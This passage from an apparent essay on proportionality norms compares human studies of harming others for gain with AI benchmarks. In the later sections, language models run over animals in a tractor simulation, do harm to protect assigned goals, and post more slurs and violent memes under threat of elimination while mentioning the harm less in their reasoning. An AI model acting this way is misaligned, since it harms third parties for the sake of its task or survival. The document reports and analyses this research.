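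The effect is fairly modest when the money and shocks are imaginary. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version of this kind, in which participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks would go to a stranger and in 37 per cent when the shocks would be their own.

*H* also depends on how the money is described. It was below 1 when deciders stood to gain money. When more shocks meant losing less money, the difference between self and stranger effectively disappeared, according to *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*. Doses of oxytocin, a hormone, restored the difference. People seem readier to hurt someone to avoid a loss than to make a profit. If so, Ana's answer could change with her baseline. Asking her about "earning 10 more" may produce a lower *H* than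 asking about "losing the 10 you usually earn", though her options are identical.

A figure for pain does not carry over to money either. *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* found that people were more willing to risk other people's money than their own. Taken at face value, that puts *H* above 1 for financial risk and below 1 for electric shocks. An author who wants to match ordinary behaviour would need a different multiplier for each kind of loss.

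### What people do and what they think permissible

A proportionality norm defines what an agent is permitted to do, but people's choices do not show what they think is permitted. Ana might stop at a ratio of 1 because she likes her neighbour, even though she thinks anything up to 5 is permitted. Or she might go to 10 and feel guilty about it. Her choices therefore do not set an upper or lower bound on the multiplier she would defend.

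Researchers find the same gap between answers to different questions. *The Neural Basis of Moral Judgement for Self and for Others* notes that "Would you do X?" and "Is it acceptable to do X?" lead to different answers and different brain activity. Judgments about imagined cases also predict behaviour poorly, which is why Crockett and colleagues used real money and real pain. This is only partly a defect for someone writing a norm, who wants to know what people would accept as a rule. People's judgments are better evidence of that than behaviour that falls short of those judgments.

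Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, asked people directly whether an action was acceptable. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking, such as painting the mailbox blue, pouring bleach on the lawn, cutting down a tree or demolishing the house. Under the study's theory, virtual bargaining, people imagine whether the two neighbours would have agreed if they could have talked it over. The neighbour would want some minimum sum for putting up with the damage. If the stranger's offer exceeds that sum, a deal was possible and Hank may go ahead, presumably sharing the money.

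The study had 360 online participants in six groups of 60. Five groups read about a stranger who offered Hank $100, $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, with a different amount for each group. In the sixth group's version, the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. All 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage. Another 100 people said how much the stranger would have to offer before Hank would let him do the same damage to Hank's own property, which gave a price for each loss.

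Levine and colleagues fitted an equation in which the log odds of acceptance rise by 0.136 for each unit on the logarithm of the offer and fall by 0.212 for each unit on the logarithm of the price of the damage. If respondents cared only about the ratio of loss to gain, the two numbers would be the same size. Because the second is larger, the offer has to become about 36 times as large to keep acceptance steady when the damage becomes 10 times as expensive (10 to the power of 0.212 / 0.136 is about 36). The tolerated ratio of loss to gain therefore falls to less than a third of what it was.

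That agrees with the earlier suggestion that *H* should fall as the harm becomes more serious. The estimate is rough, because dollars are a poor measure of wellbeing when the sums run from $100 to $1 million, and because it averages the answers of people who disagreed deeply. About 60 per cent of participants said no to every case they saw. It was rare for more than half of a group to say yes to an offer, except when Hank's son was in danger.

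People who say that Hank may not paint the mailbox for $1 million, when repainting it would cost about $50, have an *H* below 1 / 20,000 for that act, which in practice is an *H* of 0 for touching other people's property. Other people seem to apply a multiplier of around 1 and a duty to pay. Averaging the two groups would give a figure that almost nobody holds, so it would be better to report how many people refuse any trade and what ratio the others accept.

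Several theories, including Sell's theory of anger and simply adding up gains and losses, predict that people will accept the damage more readily when Hank is offered more money. To tell these theories apart, Levine and colleagues also asked how much of the money Hank should give his neighbour. People who imagine a bargain should often say half, because the neighbour could have refused the deal. People who only want Hank to care about his neighbour should name the cost of the damage. The researchers conclude that imagined agreement explains the answers across their experiments better than fixed rules or adding up gains and losses.

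If Ana's neighbour would want 30 to accept her noise and she gains only 10, they could not have agreed on a price, so she is not permitted to run the machine. On the quiet setting she gains 8 and he loses 6, so a payment of 7 would leave both better off. Imagined agreement thus gives the same results as an *H* of 1 with compensation. But a desperate neighbour would agree to very little, so the price he would accept may understate what he loses.

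### Early tests of artificial agents

Researchers have been measuring how artificial agents trade rewards against harm since at least 2023, when Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which human-written choices are labelled for acts such as lying, stealing and killing. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to compare several agents. An agent trained only to score points averaged 29.7, against 12.0 for one that chose at random, and committed 62 per cent more ethical violations than the random agent. A second agent, trained with a penalty for harmful acts, averaged 27.7 and committed only 6 per cent more violations than the random agent. It scored about 7 per cent fewer points than the first agent and committed about 35 per cent fewer violations.

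So the harm produced very little benefit. But the benchmark cannot give a ratio of *c* to *b*, because the total counts a lie and a killing as one violation each. A low count can also mislead. The two language-model agents in the comparison committed about as many violations as the random agent, but they scored barely more points, so they had hardly pursued the goal that creates the temptation.

### Goals against harms in one language model

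In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) wrote 14 goals and 18 harms that ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. They paired every goal with every harm to create 252 conflicts in which the model can keep its goal only by doing the harm. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model from Alibaba.

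Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms. Two goals lie far apart on the scale if the model nearly always judges the loss of one worse than the loss of the other, and close together if it is undecided. They then put each goal against each harm and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers. A weighted sum of the positions on the two scales, with one weight for goals and another for harms, explained about 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts they had left out of the calculation. Goals alone explained 23 per cent and harms alone 30 per cent.

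The model's answers therefore depend on both quantities, as a proportionality norm requires. A more important goal pushed the model towards harm by about the same amount whichever harm was at stake. This result fits a limit on the difference between cost and gain, but it also fits a limit on their ratio if the scales are logarithmic, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference between logarithms. The scales have no natural zero, so the comparisons cannot determine which limit the model applies or the value of *H*.

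Other researchers, including Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in *Utility Engineering* (2025), have fitted utilities to a model's choices in such comparisons and reported the utilities as a result in their own right. When the items come in amounts, the utilities can give an exchange rate between them. If a model were equally likely to choose one more hour of operation for itself or an undisturbed night for three people, the rate would be three nights to an hour. This rate would be worth quoting as a measure of how far the model favours itself only if it stayed the same when the researcher asked the question in another way.

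The results for Qwen give good reason for doubt about this. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of their conflicts into short fictional stories and changed only how the model had to find the facts or respond.

| How the model meets the conflict | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Picks one of two labelled answers | 37.5% |
| Describes its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Issues its next action as a command to a software tool | 73.8% |
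| Works through a mailbox, with the conflict spelled out | 45.3% |
| Works through a mailbox, and must infer which act saves the goal | 25.4% |
| Works through a mailbox, and must also find the relevant messages | 2.8% |

The goals and harms are the same in every row, so a single multiplier cannot explain these differences. In 84 per cent of the runs in the last row, the model neither did the harm nor refused it, so the last figure is not a sign of restraint. A low rate of harm often means only that the agent never reached the decision. Among the runs that did reach it, somewhat under a fifth ended in harm.

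Changing the format had less effect on how the conflicts ranked by risk. The conflicts in which the model leaned towards harm in the bare version mostly remained the riskier ones in the stories. A short test can therefore help a developer find the dangerous cases, even if it cannot measure how often the model would act harmfully.

Actions closely matched stated choices when the action came immediately after the choice. The model did the harm in about 98 per cent of cases after the researchers inserted the harmful answer into the transcript, and in about 3 per cent after they inserted a refusal. People would probably look consistent too if they had to act seconds after stating their choice. But in the table, an answer given in one setting does not predict an act in another.

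### Paying to spare animals

The comparison is more concrete when the agent can see how much it would give up. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a language model drives two tractors that harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it and lose no fuel, go around it and lose usually 2 units out of about 200, or leave the pasture and lose more. The model loses 10 units if it hits a rock but none if it flattens a hay bale, so the bales serve as a control for general caution.

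Nine models made 7,201 decisions in total. One version of the instructions said that the crew would be scored on its morality, without explaining what that meant, and the other did not mention morality. For five of the models, the table shows the share of encounters in which the model drove on.

| Model | Animals, morality scored | Animals, morality not mentioned | Hay bales, morality scored |
|---|---|---|---|
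| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

All nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood what they stood to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 flattened almost every hay bale but spared almost every animal, which suggests that it gave some weight to the animals themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided both bales and animals, so it might have spared the animals out of caution about damaging anything.

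The test is better evidence of which losses a model counts than of its multiplier. The tractors never ran out of fuel, and the model that spared the most animals also brought in the most corn, so *b* was close to nothing. In about 22 per cent of cases, going around used no extra fuel, and some models still drove over the animal. No multiplier permits a loss for a gain of 0, so those models must have treated the animal's death as no loss, or not considered it. Every model also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models spared farm animals more often partly because they were worth money to the farmer.

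The researchers raised the amount of fuel needed to drive around an animal to find the point at which the models would stop doing so. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17 per cent of the animals it met at 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent at 8 units. That was still less than half, and the test could not go much higher, because at 10 units avoiding a rock uses as much fuel as hitting it. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by only about 4 percentage points over the same range. A model with a strict cap would switch suddenly at one amount of fuel. These models instead became gradually more likely to kill, so a single figure for their ratio would hide how often they choose each option.

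Small changes to the instructions mattered more than how much the model lost by sparing animals. Adding four lines on how to operate the tractor, which did not mention animals, raised Sonnet's kill rate from about 3 to 18 per cent and Gemini's from about 4 to 39. A neutral passage of the same length had no such effect. Switching off Haiku's step-by-step reasoning raised its kill rate from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent. When Brazilek and colleagues told Sonnet and Haiku that the score included their treatment of animals, both killed fewer than 1 per cent of them. A developer who measured a model's *H* under one set of instructions would therefore know little about its *H* under another.

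### Harm under pressure to survive

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's stake and kept the harm the same. Ten models chose which memes to post in a simulated online market and earned points, called karma, based on how popular the memes were. Some memes contained slurs, mocked a disability, presented made-up claims about public figures as fact or called for violence. The researchers warned the models that the market might remove such content. In the ordinary condition the models simply tried to do well, while in the other they would be eliminated if they missed a target.

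When threatened with elimination, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39.13 to 60.87 per cent. The models also mentioned the harm less often in their written reasoning, although they recognised most of the same memes as harmful when asked to judge them outside the market.

Every model moved in the same direction, which is good evidence that the pressure had an effect. The sizes of the shifts are much less certain. Sakib and colleagues state that every experiment used 98 cases, but no whole number out of 98 gives 39.13 per cent. Nine out of 23 gives 39.13 per cent, and 14 out of 23 gives 60.87 per cent. If those are the real counts, GPT-5.1's large jump is a difference of five choices.

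A norm with a fixed multiplier would allow a person to do more harm to save his life than to earn a bonus, since a larger *b* permits a larger *c*. The result resembles this pattern, but a further test suggests that the models chose whatever they expected to score well, whether for themselves or for someone else. When Sakib and colleagues had three of the models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, the models recommended harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points on average. If concern for their own survival had been the cause, the rate should have fallen.

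### Whose ratio is it?

Crockett's deciders took home real money, whereas Qwen's goals came from a prompt, the fuel on the farm belonged to an imaginary family, and no one has shown that losing at memes matters to a model. Because an assigned goal is not the model's own interest, the experiments on models measure how much harm a model will do for the sake of a task. The nearest human comparison is an employee acting for a firm. The experiments do not show whether a model claims an agent-centred prerogative.

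Ana needs that figure for her scheduler anyway. Its designer could test it on many nights with different gains for Ana and losses for the neighbour, including nights when running the machine gains Ana nothing and nights when the neighbour is away. Running the machine for no gain while he is asleep would show that the program gives his sleep no weight, while leaving it off even when he is away would show only caution. The designer should repeat the test with reworded instructions, and with the program actually switching the machine on instead of answering a question about it. Runs in which the program neither switches the machine on nor chooses to leave it off should be recorded separately.

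Even if the scheduler passes by stopping at exactly the ratio that the street's residents call acceptable, that ratio may be a bad one. The wheelchair that learned from pedestrians showed that copying people works well only when they set a good example, and a survey has the same weakness. If all ten households sincerely called a ratio of 5 acceptable, the survey would be accurate, but they would still be worse off with every machine running than on a silent night.
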